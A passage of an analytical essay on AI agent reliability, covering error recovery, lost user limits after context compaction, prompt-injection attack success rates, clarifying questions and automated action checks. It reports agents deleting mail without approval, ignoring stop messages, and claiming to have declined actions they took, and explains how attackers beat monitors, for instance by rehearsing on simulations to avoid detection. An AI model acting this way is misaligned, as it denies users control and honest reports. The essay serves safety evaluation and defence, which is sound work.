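Recovery matters so much because 95% of runs make at least one error within 100 steps, and their survival depends on what happens afterwards. Preventing errors also helps. Halving q with no recovery raises survival to 31%, the same as a recovery rate of 5%, but a long enough run will contain errors at any realistic q. Recovery doesn't make long tasks safe either, since only 1% of runs survive 1,000 steps even with r at 25%.

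Measured recovery rates vary widely. In *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark in which agents take over after an error, the best model, GPT-6.1-sol, completed 16% of recoveries unaided and 27% when given a repair plan. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), agents that failed a goal met it within three further checks 84% of the time on shorter workloads and 70% of the time on workloads about 16 times as long.

The two benchmarks measure different things, but much of the gap probably comes from whether anything alerts the agent to its mistake. In *SkillHorizon*, the agent tries again when a check fails. *ASIWorld* (2026), which places agents in a simulated survival world, reports the same contrast. Most agents eventually got past explicit error messages, though one was rejected 468 times before it had placed seven buildings properly. Agents did much worse at remembering details when no error message prompted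 them.

Agents often fail even when they notice a mistake. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) had six computer-using agents continue from states that already contained an error. They completed the task in 15.6% of runs where they recognised the error and 12.2% of runs where they didn't.

Wang, Wen and colleagues used a language model to examine 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the mistaken belief appeared before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Agents attempted a correction in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, and never fully removed the error. Often the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it. The sample excluded runs that recovered and succeeded, so these figures show how attempts at recovery fail but make agents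 look worse than they are.

An agent can complete a task without fixing an earlier error. In one part of *SecondChance*, 40 of the 84 runs that went on to pass the task's own test left the original error in place. For example, an agent might send a customer the right invoice but never restore a record it damaged along the way.

### Misreading the goal and slipping on a step

A misread goal works differently from a slip. Suppose an agent reads the goal of a task correctly 95% of the time, then carries out each of 100 steps with 99.9% accuracy. Its chance of doing what the user wanted is

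0.95 × 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 0.95 × 0.905 ≈ 86%.

Increasing step accuracy to 99.99% would raise the success rate to 94%. Perfect execution would raise it only to 95%, because in the other 5% of runs the agent misreads the goal and does the wrong job. On tasks of up to about 51 steps, misread goals cause more of this agent's failures than slips do, but slips cause more on longer tasks.

If the agent guesses the goal once and gets it wrong, the error affects all 100 steps, but most runs avoid it entirely. If the agent had to guess again at every step, with a 95% chance of being right each time, it would get all 100 right less than 1% of the time. Better execution can make the runs with a wrong guess worse. An agent that used to fail halfway through the wrong deletion will now complete it, much as the stronger models in Shayegani and colleagues' tests completed more of the harmful actions they attempted.

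The 95% ceiling also depends on the agent guessing only once, at the start. An agent cleaning up an inbox has to guess again when it finds a folder named "Old, keep?". If a task contains three such guesses, each independent and right 95% of the time, the ceiling drops to 86% and overall success to 78%.

Recovery is unlikely to help much, because a misread goal rarely produces an error message. If an agent archives an email because it misread the goal, the mail server carries out the request and every check passes. In the recovery model, r is close to zero until someone compares the work with what the user wanted, for example by asking the user a question partway through.

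In ten of the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, a managing agent gave its team a garbled or substituted task description, so the agents that answered never received the real question. Returning the agents to their state just before the fault would have been enough to fix only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agents would have repeated it after being reset.

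Mistakes about what to do also seem more likely to be the first in a run. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), errors of reasoning and planning made up 46% of the first mistakes in a run but 35% of all mistakes. Errors in carrying out actions made up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. After a first mistake, 69.5% of runs never recovered to solve the task. Not every planning error is a misreading of the user, but this pattern suggests that a developer who counts all errors equally will spend too much effort on faulty actions and too little on the decisions that led to them.

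### Limits that disappear during a session

An agent can also start with the right reading of the user's intent and lose it when the software summarises a long session, which is called compaction. Summer Yue blamed compaction when OpenClaw ignored her instruction to do nothing without approval.

She had typed that instruction into the chat. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, OpenClaw also keeps a memory file that survives compaction, but the agent added her rule to that file only afterwards. Her explanation is plausible because compaction can remove an instruction that exists only in the chat.

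But nobody seems to have published the summary that would confirm it, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) cites Yue's own account for the cause. Yue wasn't certain that this explanation was complete. In replies quoted by Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she had earlier deleted all the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one and hadn't figured this part out yet.

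The agent's account seems to contradict hers, but it is weak evidence of what the agent had in its context during the deletions. LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports that the agent admitted to remembering the rule and breaking it. Yue had just asked it why it acted without her approval, so it would have learned of the rule again from her question.

Compaction also can't explain everything. Yue's screenshot, described by Willison (2026), shows that she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" within about two minutes while the agent kept issuing commands. A summary made before those messages can't have removed them. Commenters cited by Tom's Hardware said that OpenClaw recognises a plain "stop" as a built-in command. If so, her longer messages may not have triggered it.

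An experiment modelled on the incident shows that compaction can cause this kind of failure. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest deletions from an inbox and not to act until told. Once the session passed 100,000 tokens (chunks of text), the software compacted it into a summary. A scripted message then told the agent to continue, but did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before the summary in any of the 100 sessions, but deleted mail afterwards in 30 of them.

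The summary omitted the limit in 75 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted mail in 28 of those 75, and in two of the 25 sessions in which the summary kept the limit. Repeating the limit straight after the summary cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one session that Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe, the summary also changed the agent's goal from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional mail and spam.

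*The Missing Boundary* (2026) separates the effect of losing the limits from the other effects of summarising. Agents never crossed their limits when they had the full history or a summary that kept the limits, but they did in 87% of runs when the summary left the limits out. The scenarios deliberately gave the agents a reason and an opportunity to overstep, so the 87% does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary sessions. The comparison does show that the missing limits, rather than summarising itself, led agents to overstep.

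Limits stated in a long conversation often don't survive when it is summarized. Wang, Zhang and colleagues placed limits in long conversations and found that the summaries they tested kept 17% of them on average. Far more survived in shorter histories, with about 90% kept in one set of 10,000-token sessions. Most of the models in these tests were small, but Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found losses in leading models too. Their agents had to rebuild two existing programs under three rules: no copying, no internet access, and no building on the original. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth.

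The rate at which rules are lost falls over successive summaries. About a third of the rules remained after ten summaries, whereas fewer than 2% would have if each rule had a two-thirds chance of surviving each one. A rule that makes it into the first summary probably tends to get copied into the next, so the first summary may be where a rule is most likely to be lost.

Task scores can stay high after an agent compacts its context into a summary that omits the user's limits, because the agent still knows what to make. For the two models with the largest context windows that compacted often enough to test, Salle and colleagues found that compacting earlier, and therefore more often, made no measurable difference to task performance. An agent can recover its progress by rereading the files it has written, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. In real coding sessions, summaries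 dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

A model with room for more text would need fewer summaries, but that may not fully solve the problem. *Governance Decay* (2026) cites Gamage's finding that prohibitions lose their effect as a conversation gets longer, even when they are not deleted. Wang, Zhang and colleagues instead had a separate program pick out the user's limits and attach them to each summary. More than 90% of the limits then survived, and models chose the action that respected the limit in 93% to 96% of test questions.

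## What happens when the wording is chosen to cause a misreading?

In the compaction experiments, the summaries dropped limits at random. Someone who chooses wording to cause a misreading relies much less on chance, and can repeat at will a failure that ordinary users almost never encounter.

### From an average to a maximum

Let p(x) be the probability that an agent misreads the request x, and D(x) the share of all requests that are x. The average misreading rate is

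Σ D(x) p(x), summing over every request x.

A request that almost nobody sends barely affects this sum, even if the agent always gets it wrong. Someone who wants the agent to fail, and can choose any x in a set S, gets a different quantity:

max p(x), over every x in S.

When someone chooses wording to cause a misreading, how rare that wording is in ordinary use no longer limits how often the agent misreads it. Suppose the agent always misreads a phrasing that appears in one of every ten million ordinary requests. A person who knows the phrasing can cause a misreading with every message.

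In a prompt injection, the attacker usually controls only part of x. The user writes a request u, and the attacker writes z, perhaps an email that the agent will read along the way. If p(u, z) is the chance that the agent obeys the email, the attacker is after

max E[p(u, z)], over every z the attacker could write, with u drawn from ordinary requests.

The variety of users' requests still offers some protection, since an email that works only when the user asks for a summary will fail for any other request. But the attacker doesn't have to pick a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes, as Anthropic points out in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1.

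Nobody can calculate the highest failure rate that chosen wording can cause in a language model, so attackers and testers have to search for it. Random testing without a failure gives an upper bound on the average failure rate, while a search that finds a failure gives a lower bound on the maximum. A search that finds no failure doesn't give an upper bound on the maximum, because a longer search might have found one.

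An attacker who searches for bad cases also reaches them sooner than ordinary users do. In the earlier example of Jones and colleagues' forecasting method, ordinary users would have to send ten million queries to come across one that fails about once in six tries. An attacker with a good search method might need far fewer.

### Harmless wording, found by search

Somebody can choose a realistic, benign request because it causes the agent to make a mistake. AutoElicit, the method introduced in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, searches for such requests automatically. Jones and colleagues (a different group from the forecasters) started with 66 harmless tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer. For each task, a language model proposed plausible harms and small changes to the wording that might cause them. Other models filtered out the weak proposals, leaving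 361.

The search then gave each reworded request to a real agent. If nothing went wrong, a model studied what the agent had done and rewrote the request, for up to ten rounds. Every version had to sound like something a user might say, without asking for the harm. The researchers excluded slips, such as clicking Delete instead of Save, and counted only harms that the agent worked towards because it misunderstood what the user wanted, so these are misreadings in the sense used here.

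With Claude Haiku 4.5, the search succeeded from 72.5% of 109 starting points in operating-system tasks, and from 60.8% of 194 in tasks involving several applications. These figures cover only tasks that had produced no harm in five runs with the original wording. Five clean runs are weak evidence that a task is safe. Even so, the search found a harmful version of each of the 14 operating-system tasks. About one search in ten ended in harm that the scoring model rated high or critical. In one recurring pattern, a vague request to clean something up led the agent to delete too much.

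None of these percentages measures how often Haiku does harm in everyday use. The 72.5% is the share of searches that succeeded, and each search began with promising wording, had up to ten rounds and stopped at the first success. If every round had an independent 12% chance of success, a ten-round search would succeed 72% of the time. That 12% would apply only to the kind of wording used in these searches, and nobody has measured how often users happen to write it. If such phrasings make up one request in 100,000, they can cause harm in at most that share of requests.

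The scoring model also made mistakes. Human reviewers confirmed 79.5% of the harms they checked. If that share holds for the operating-system tasks, the 72.5% drops to about 58%.

AutoElicit shows that harmful misreadings of ordinary-sounding requests exist and are cheap to find. Generating the 361 starting points cost a few hundred dollars. Some of the results also carried over to other models. Jones and colleagues gave seven other agents 117 requests that humans had confirmed as harmful for Haiku or Claude Opus 4.5, running each request three times per agent. Depending on the agent, between 35.0% and 53.8% of the requests caused harm at least once. A person can therefore search for such requests on one model and have a fair chance of success using them on another.

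Newer models may be harder to mislead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes workplace tasks that testers deliberately filled with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Astra caused an unintended outcome in 3.4% of runs, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the card doesn't describe a search for wording that misleads Astra in particular, and such a search could well find a much higher rate.

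### Zero successes in 720 attempts

In a July 2026 study commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tested hostile wording by running 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on coding agents. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 running with auto mode, Anthropic's action check. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex with Codex's own action check, 42 of 720 attempts succeeded (5.83%).

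By the 3/n rule, no successes in 720 independent attempts means the attack success rate is below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. But if each attack either always works on a model or never does, repeat runs add no information, so the effective sample size is 72 and the upper bound is about 4%. The right bound is probably between the two, because agents vary from run to run.

The test is also weak evidence of how much the action check adds for Claude. Without the check, the average success rate against the Claude models was 0.09%, which appears to be two successes in 2,160 attempts. The difference between two and zero could easily be luck. The difference is much clearer for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the success rate against it without an action check was 19.03%.

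Both ceilings apply only to attacks produced in the same way as these 72, which were tuned on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic notes that every model in the test therefore faced them as unseen attacks. This is reasonable for comparing models but a weakness for estimating risk, because someone who wants to hijack Opus 5 will practise attacks on that model.

A few weeks after Anthropic published the result, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he says works 80% of the time, according to Willison's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026). Even if he is right, the ceilings of 0.4% and 4% were not wrong, because they describe a typical attack from Trajectory Labs' collection and Rehberger was looking for one attack that works.

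Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the action check in isolation. It inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of successful ones to use in strengthening the check. On a second set that Anthropic never saw, the strengthened check caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its false-negative rate, the share of dangerous actions it let through, fell from 12% to 7%.

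This 7% is compatible with zero in 720 because Trajectory Labs' attacks had to fool the model before the action check applied. Anthropic also warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, since Apollo designed its attacks to find the check's weak points. The gain on the second set is good evidence that Anthropic fixed more than the examples it was shown. But Apollo had evidently run that set against the old version too, since it compared the two versions. The retest therefore doesn't show how the new version would fare against someone searching for its remaining gaps.

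### The same model against a stronger attacker

Anthropic has also published results for two attackers on the same scenarios. The security firm Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. Each attacker had 200 attempts per scenario. The table shows the results from Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card for models that reason before answering and have no extra safeguards against prompt injection.

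| Model | First attacker: attempts that succeeded | First attacker: scenarios broken | Stronger attacker: attempts that succeeded | Stronger attacker: scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |

On the same scenarios, Opus 5 resisted 97% of the first attacker's attempts and 9% of the second's. Anyone choosing between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 on the first attacker's results would have picked Opus 5, which did much worse than Fable 5.1 against the second.

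These figures describe products more than individual models. When a request sets off certain safety filters, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the table includes its answers. All of the stronger attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 occurred when Opus 4.8 was answering.

Safeguards can greatly improve the average without fixing the worst case. Anthropic's scanner looks for planted instructions before the model acts on them. It cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios.

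Anthropic calls the stronger attacker a useful stress test but not a realistic threat, because the attacker trained on the scenarios used in the test. That seems fair, and 90.93% is not a forecast of what will happen to customers. But the first attacker also trained on those scenarios, so this advantage doesn't explain the gap between the two columns.

*GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model of that name, which OpenAI trained to attack other models. The model found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the prompt-injection scenarios in a set it hadn't trained on, while human testers succeeded in 13%. If OpenAI had relied on human testers alone, most of the vulnerable scenarios would have looked safe.

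Developers can lower a model's worst-case failure rate by training it against a strong attacker. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT‑Red's attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol now fails on only 0.05% of GPT‑Red's direct injections, in which the user, not a third party, tries to override the agent's standing instructions. Without an action check, however, the same model failed in 19.03% of Trajectory Labs' attempts. Those attempts used planted instructions, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that near-immunity to one attacker is a poor guide to how a model will do against another.

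### How repeated tries add up

An attacker who fails once can often try again. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds follows the same formula as the chance of at least one misreading. At the 0.09% success rate that Trajectory Labs measured for Claude models without an action check, that chance is 0.9% for ten tries, 8.6% for 100 and 59% for 1,000.

The 59% is rough. If the 0.09% does rest on two successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.33%, and the chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries anywhere from 11% to 96%.

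Real tries also aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on an older model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one try, 33.6% within ten tries and 63% within 100. The formula predicts 38% for ten tries, which is close, but 99% for 100. A mix of vulnerable and invulnerable scenarios would explain the difference. If attacks succeeded on 7.5% of tries in 63% of scenarios and never in the others, the success rates would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly what Gray Swan measured.

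When some targets are more vulnerable than others, repeated tries help an attacker less if the target is random. In the extreme case, where 0.09% of targets always give way and the rest never do, 1,000 tries against one random target are no more likely to succeed than a single try. An attacker who can choose the target only needs to find one of the weak ones.

Attackers can also succeed more often than the formula predicts by learning from their failures. VentureBeat reports a test by the security company Promptfoo in which attempts to get harmful answers out of GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at first and 78.5% of the time over conversations of several turns. OpenAI now accounts for persistence in one of its tests for Astra, which the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attacks.

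Developers increasingly report how often attacks succeed within a fixed number of tries. On a Gray Swan benchmark of planted instructions, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.4% of the time on one try and 4.8% within 15. Anthropic's earlier card for the same model had put the 15-try rate at 2.0%, before the benchmark gained nine scenarios and several hundred attacks, and before the tests included answers from the older stand-in model. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists 99.79% of single attempts in an internal test. At that rate, 15 independent tries would succeed about 3% of the time. The 15-try rate on the Gray Swan benchmark was 8.5%, so a per-try success rate measured on one set of attacks can't be assumed to hold for another.

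A low success rate is also less reassuring when many people are trying. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports on a large public competition, held by 2026, in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts. Only 3.2% succeeded, but that amounted to 8,648 attacks, and at least one succeeded against each of the 13 models. Attacks on the most resistant model, Opus 4.5, succeeded 0.5% of the time. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies, so a strategy one participant discovered could have worked for many others.

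Attackers usually get fewer tries in real use than in a test. Anthropic argues that real attackers don't know how their target is set up, and that every failed attempt makes detection more likely. If this holds, it matters a great deal. When each try has a 0.09% chance of success, stopping an attacker after 15 tries instead of 1,000 cuts the chance that at least one succeeds from 59% to 1.3%.

An attacker can often practise on a copy of the target, because anyone can install a coding agent and attack it themselves. OpenAI used GPT‑Red in a similar way against an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. GPT‑Red refined its attacks on a simulation of the agent, then used the result on the real one. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and to cancel another customer's order. Because the practice took place in a simulation, anyone watching the real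 machine would have had few failed attempts to notice.

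## Can asking first or checking each action close the gap?

An agent that is unsure what a request means can ask before it acts. A deployer can also add a check that reviews each action. Neither safeguard requires the agent to infer intent more accurately, but both take time, and both fail when nobody recognises that an action is dangerous.

### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the agent's best guess is wrong with probability ε, a misreading costs C, and a question costs c in the user's time and patience. Acting at once costs εC on average. If the answer settles the matter, asking costs c. So the agent should ask when

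εC > c, or equivalently ε > c/C.

If a misreading does 10,000 times as much harm as a question, the agent should ask whenever its chance of misreading is above 0.01%. An agent that is 99.9% sure should still ask, because acting would do 10 times as much harm on average as asking.

This rule assumes that the agent would otherwise act on its best guess, but a safer action may be available. In the mailbox example, deleting at once costs $150 on average, so a question that costs $3 looks like a bargain. But archiving costs only $1.94 on average, so the agent should archive without asking unless a question costs less than that. The general rule compares the best action before the answer with the best action after it:

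value of a question = minₐ E[L(a, t)] − E[minₐ E[L(a, t) | answer]].

The agent should ask a question when this value, which decision theorists call the value of information, exceeds c. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. A question has no value if every possible answer would lead to the same action. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) applies this principle in a benchmark where a program calculates how much each missing fact could change the best decision. The agent also has to ask in time, since asking which messages to keep doesn't help after they have been deleted.

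In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models apply the rule. The model lists what the user might want, gives each possibility a probability, and simulates the answers to each candidate question. In one test, the model earned 1 point for identifying an animal or 10 for diagnosing a disease, with the same penalty per question in both games. It asked more questions about the disease, as it should. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task, model and question penalty.

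The rule did worse when each question carried a large penalty. At the highest penalty in one series, an agent using the rule scored −0.96 and one that never asked scored 0, so the rule led the agent to ask questions that weren't worth the penalty. The models' probabilities were also less accurate for diseases than for animals, although accuracy mattered more for diseases.

### Can an agent tell when it is in doubt?

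Models report their confidence far too coarsely for a threshold of 0.01%. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and to rate their confidence in whole numbers from 0 to 100. The smallest nonzero chance of error this scale can record is 1%, a hundred times the threshold. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at 100 on 68.4% of the questions and was right on 79% of those.

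A finer scale probably wouldn't help. The models' ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better on a scale of 0 to 20 than on one of 0 to 100. Even if a model reported 99.99% confidence, a tester would need 30,000 answers with that rating, all correct, to support it by the 3/n rule.

Agents are also overconfident about whole tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted success 77% of the time. Reviewing finished work didn't help much. Predictions made before starting tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, though the difference wasn't always significant. Telling the agent to look for bugs in the work gave the most realistic estimates.

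Part of the trouble is that a single confidence rating mixes two kinds of doubt. An agent told to "find me a shirt" may be unsure because hundreds of shirts look alike or because the user never gave a size, but it needs to ask a question only in the second case. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents report doubt about the request separately from doubt about the next action, and ask whenever the first passed a threshold. Half of the test tasks lacked some necessary detail. On simulated household tasks, separating the two kinds of doubt raised a combined score for asking when necessary and only when necessary by 73% over a single confidence rating, averaged across five models.

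Estimates like these can help when the stakes are moderate. If a misreading is 20 times as bad as a question, the threshold is 5%, and an agent might recognise that much doubt. At very high stakes, the agent hardly needs an estimate, because it can ask before every grave action, as long as it recognises them. Even if the agent in the million-action example were a hundred times more accurate on grave actions, taking one without asking would lead to an average loss of 2, which is still more than the loss from a question.

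### Agents often act when they should hold back

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested whether agents hold back when they should, either by refusing or by asking. Their benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, and the agent should carry out one and hold back on the other. In one pair, the user wants a briefing written from the approved 2024 draft of a policy. The agent should hold back when the file is labelled 2024 but the official register lists the approved version as 2025.

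An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and random choice scores at most 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, the models were right 80.6% of the time when they should act and 59.1% when they should hold back. The average paired score was 45.7%, close to the about 48% we would expect if the two abilities were unrelated. So we seem to be able to predict almost nothing about whether an agent will notice that it should stop from how good it is at a task.

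The agents correctly held back on 58.5% of tasks that would change something and 61.8% of tasks that only called for a report, so they were no more careful when an action would have consequences. This is a serious problem for asking before every high-stakes action, because the agent has to treat those actions differently from others.

Some agents noticed the problem too late. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook a seat on the next one, several cancelled the flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 115 runs (2.6% of those where the agent should have held back), the agent took the action and then told the user it had declined, so a user who believed it would have no reason to look for the damage.

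Half the tasks in this benchmark are traps, so we can't use the 59.1% figure to predict how often an agent will overstep in ordinary use. Newer models may also do better, since Claude and Gemini models improved at holding back from one generation to the next. But GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at holding back, so a deployer has to test each release for restraint separately.

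### Choosing a threshold from past cases

Conformal prediction uses a model's confidence without assuming it is accurate. The method measures how wrong the model's confidence was on past cases and uses the result to set the threshold for asking. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) was an early application of the method to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. In one example, a robot was told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there was a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.

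The procedure has four steps.

1. The developer collects a calibration set of, say, 400 past situations and labels each with the option the user wanted.
2. For each situation, the language model gives every option a probability. The score is one minus the probability of the option the user wanted, so a high score means the model had nearly ruled out the right answer.
3. The developer sorts the scores and picks a cut-off, q. For an error rate of 15%, q is the 341st lowest score, because 401 × 0.85 rounds up to 341.
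4. For a new request, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If exactly one option survives, the robot acts on it. Otherwise it asks.

Suppose q is 0.8, so the robot keeps only options with a probability of 20% or more. If the model gives the plastic bowl 60% and the metal one 30%, the robot asks. If it gives them 90% and 5%, the robot picks up the plastic bowl.

The guarantee comes from counting places in the ranking. If the new request comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places. The chance that it falls within the lowest 341 is therefore 341/401, or just over 85%, and when it does, the right option is kept. This holds however bad the model's probabilities are, because a worse model just means that more options are kept and more questions are asked. In a kitchen test, Ren and colleagues' robot chose the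 right plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of trials. When they swapped in GPT-3.5, a weaker model for this purpose, the success rate stayed at 87% but the robot asked for help in 86% of trials.

A strict target requires many more labelled cases. With 400 cases, the lowest error rate the method can certify is 1/401, or about 0.25%. Certifying 0.01% takes 9,999 cases. At the speed Ren and colleagues report for simple tasks, labelling them would take about 37 hours, which is feasible. But the highest score among them would then set the cut-off. If the model gave the right option a probability of 0.1% in even one case, the agent would have to ask whenever any alternative reached 0.1%, which would probably be in nearly every case.

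### The guarantee is an average

The 85% is an average over requests, so it may not hold for a particular user or kind of request. In the mailbox example, suppose the model correctly assigns a 97% probability to deletion and 3% to archiving, and the cut-off removes anything below 5%. Only deletion remains, so the agent deletes the mail without asking. It always misreads the 3% of users who wanted their mail kept, even though a 95% guarantee still holds.

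Errors can also be concentrated in the most dangerous actions. In the million-action example, one action in a thousand is grave, so an AI with an overall error rate of 0.1% could get every grave action wrong. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, calculate this effect for the separate fields of a tool call, such as the recipient and the text of an email. If one kind of field makes up a share p of all fields, an overall limit α on the violation rate guarantees only that the rate for that kind stays below α/p. Fields such as the recipient or the payment account made up about 12% of their data, so a 1% overall limit would allow about 8% of those fields to go wrong.

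Rahman and colleagues' remedy is to calibrate each kind of field separately. This works for recipients, which are common enough. Passwords and other credentials appeared at most 22 times in a calibration set, so the lowest rate they could certify for credentials alone was 1/23, or about 4%. A developer can pool rare kinds, but then the guarantee is an average over the pool. A tight limit on a rare and serious mistake still requires collecting many examples of the situations in which it could occur.

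The counting argument also fails if new requests don't resemble the calibration set. This can happen when people start speaking their requests instead of typing them, or when someone words a request to mislead the agent. Ren and colleagues also assume that people answer the robot's questions correctly. A user who hasn't decided what to do with the folder named "Old, keep?" can't give a correct answer.

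### From robots to software agents

Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, apply a related method to agents that operate a phone. A model scores the risk of each proposed tap or keystroke, and the system carries out only those below a cut-off. If k harmful actions in a calibration set of n would get past the cut-off, the developer chooses the highest cut-off for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 1,075 calibration actions and a 5% limit, at most 52 harmful ones may get through. The formula limits harmful actions as a share of everything the agent proposes, including what the system holds back. Feng and colleagues say that a user who sets the limit, α, to 1% can expect no more than 1% of the actions carried out to be harmful, which slightly overstates the guarantee. If the system holds back half of the proposals, up to 2% of the actions it carries out could be harmful.

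On tasks designed to invite harm, CORA intervened at the right moments far more often than other safeguards did, but its harm rate was 4.4%, compared with 3.6% for one of the phone agents running without any safeguard. It interfered with only 0.4% of steps in the harmless tasks that Feng and colleagues wrote, yet its false-positive rate was 54% on another team's benchmark. These last two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but such a large gap suggests that a cut-off that works well for one set of tasks may work badly for another.

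In long tasks, accurate confidence at each step doesn't give accurate confidence in the whole run. Suppose an agent is right 95% of the time at each of ten steps and reports 95% confidence each time. If its errors are independent, about 60% of runs contain no error. If all the errors fall in the same few runs, 95% contain no error, and if no run ever contains two errors, 50% do. The agent reports the same confidence in all three cases. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found that errors in real runs do depend on each other, and that agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number.

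One approach is to calibrate on whole runs. Ren and colleagues scored each run by the lowest confidence given to any correct step. Their food-sorting robot met its target of 75% almost exactly, but it asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) also calibrates on complete runs, and it monitors for signs that conditions have changed since calibration. If it detects them, the agent can stop, look things up again or call a person. According to the paper, sending every case to a person may be safe but isn't useful.

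### An automatic check on each action

Auto mode, the action check in Anthropic's coding agent, carries no statistical guarantee, but it has had much more real use. It replaces most of the prompts that ask a user to approve a command. The agent needs no check to read or search files, or to edit files inside the project, where the user can review and undo the changes. A language model must approve other actions, including shell commands and anything that reaches outside the project.

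That model receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the model to approve an action it should block, and removes the results of earlier commands because planted instructions tend to arrive in them. As a result, the model has less information about the situation. If the agent cancels "job abc123", for example, the model can't determine whether the agent looked up that name or invented it.

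The check works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no without reasoning and leans towards blocking. If it objects, the same model looks again and reasons through the case before deciding. In March 2026, Anthropic reported these results:

| | Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real actions | Dangerous actions let through, out of 52 real overreaching actions |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
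| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, at the price of letting more than twice as many dangerous actions through. A false-negative rate of 17% on 52 actions means about nine misses. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions in small samples, gives the range of true rates compatible with that result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

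The check missed 9 of 52 overreaching actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 9.4% to 29.7% for its miss rate. It could therefore miss anywhere from about one overreaching action in eleven to nearly one in three. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they aren't a random sample and leave out any overreach that nobody noticed.

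Suppose that one in 10,000 of the actions the check sees is dangerous. Ten million actions then include 1,000 dangerous ones. The check stops most of them but lets through about 170, or anywhere from 94 to 297. It also blocks about 40,000 harmless actions, so roughly 98% of its blocks are false alarms. Passing every block to a person would bring back the interruptions that auto mode is meant to remove. Instead, the agent receives the reason for the block and looks for another way, and the user steps in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

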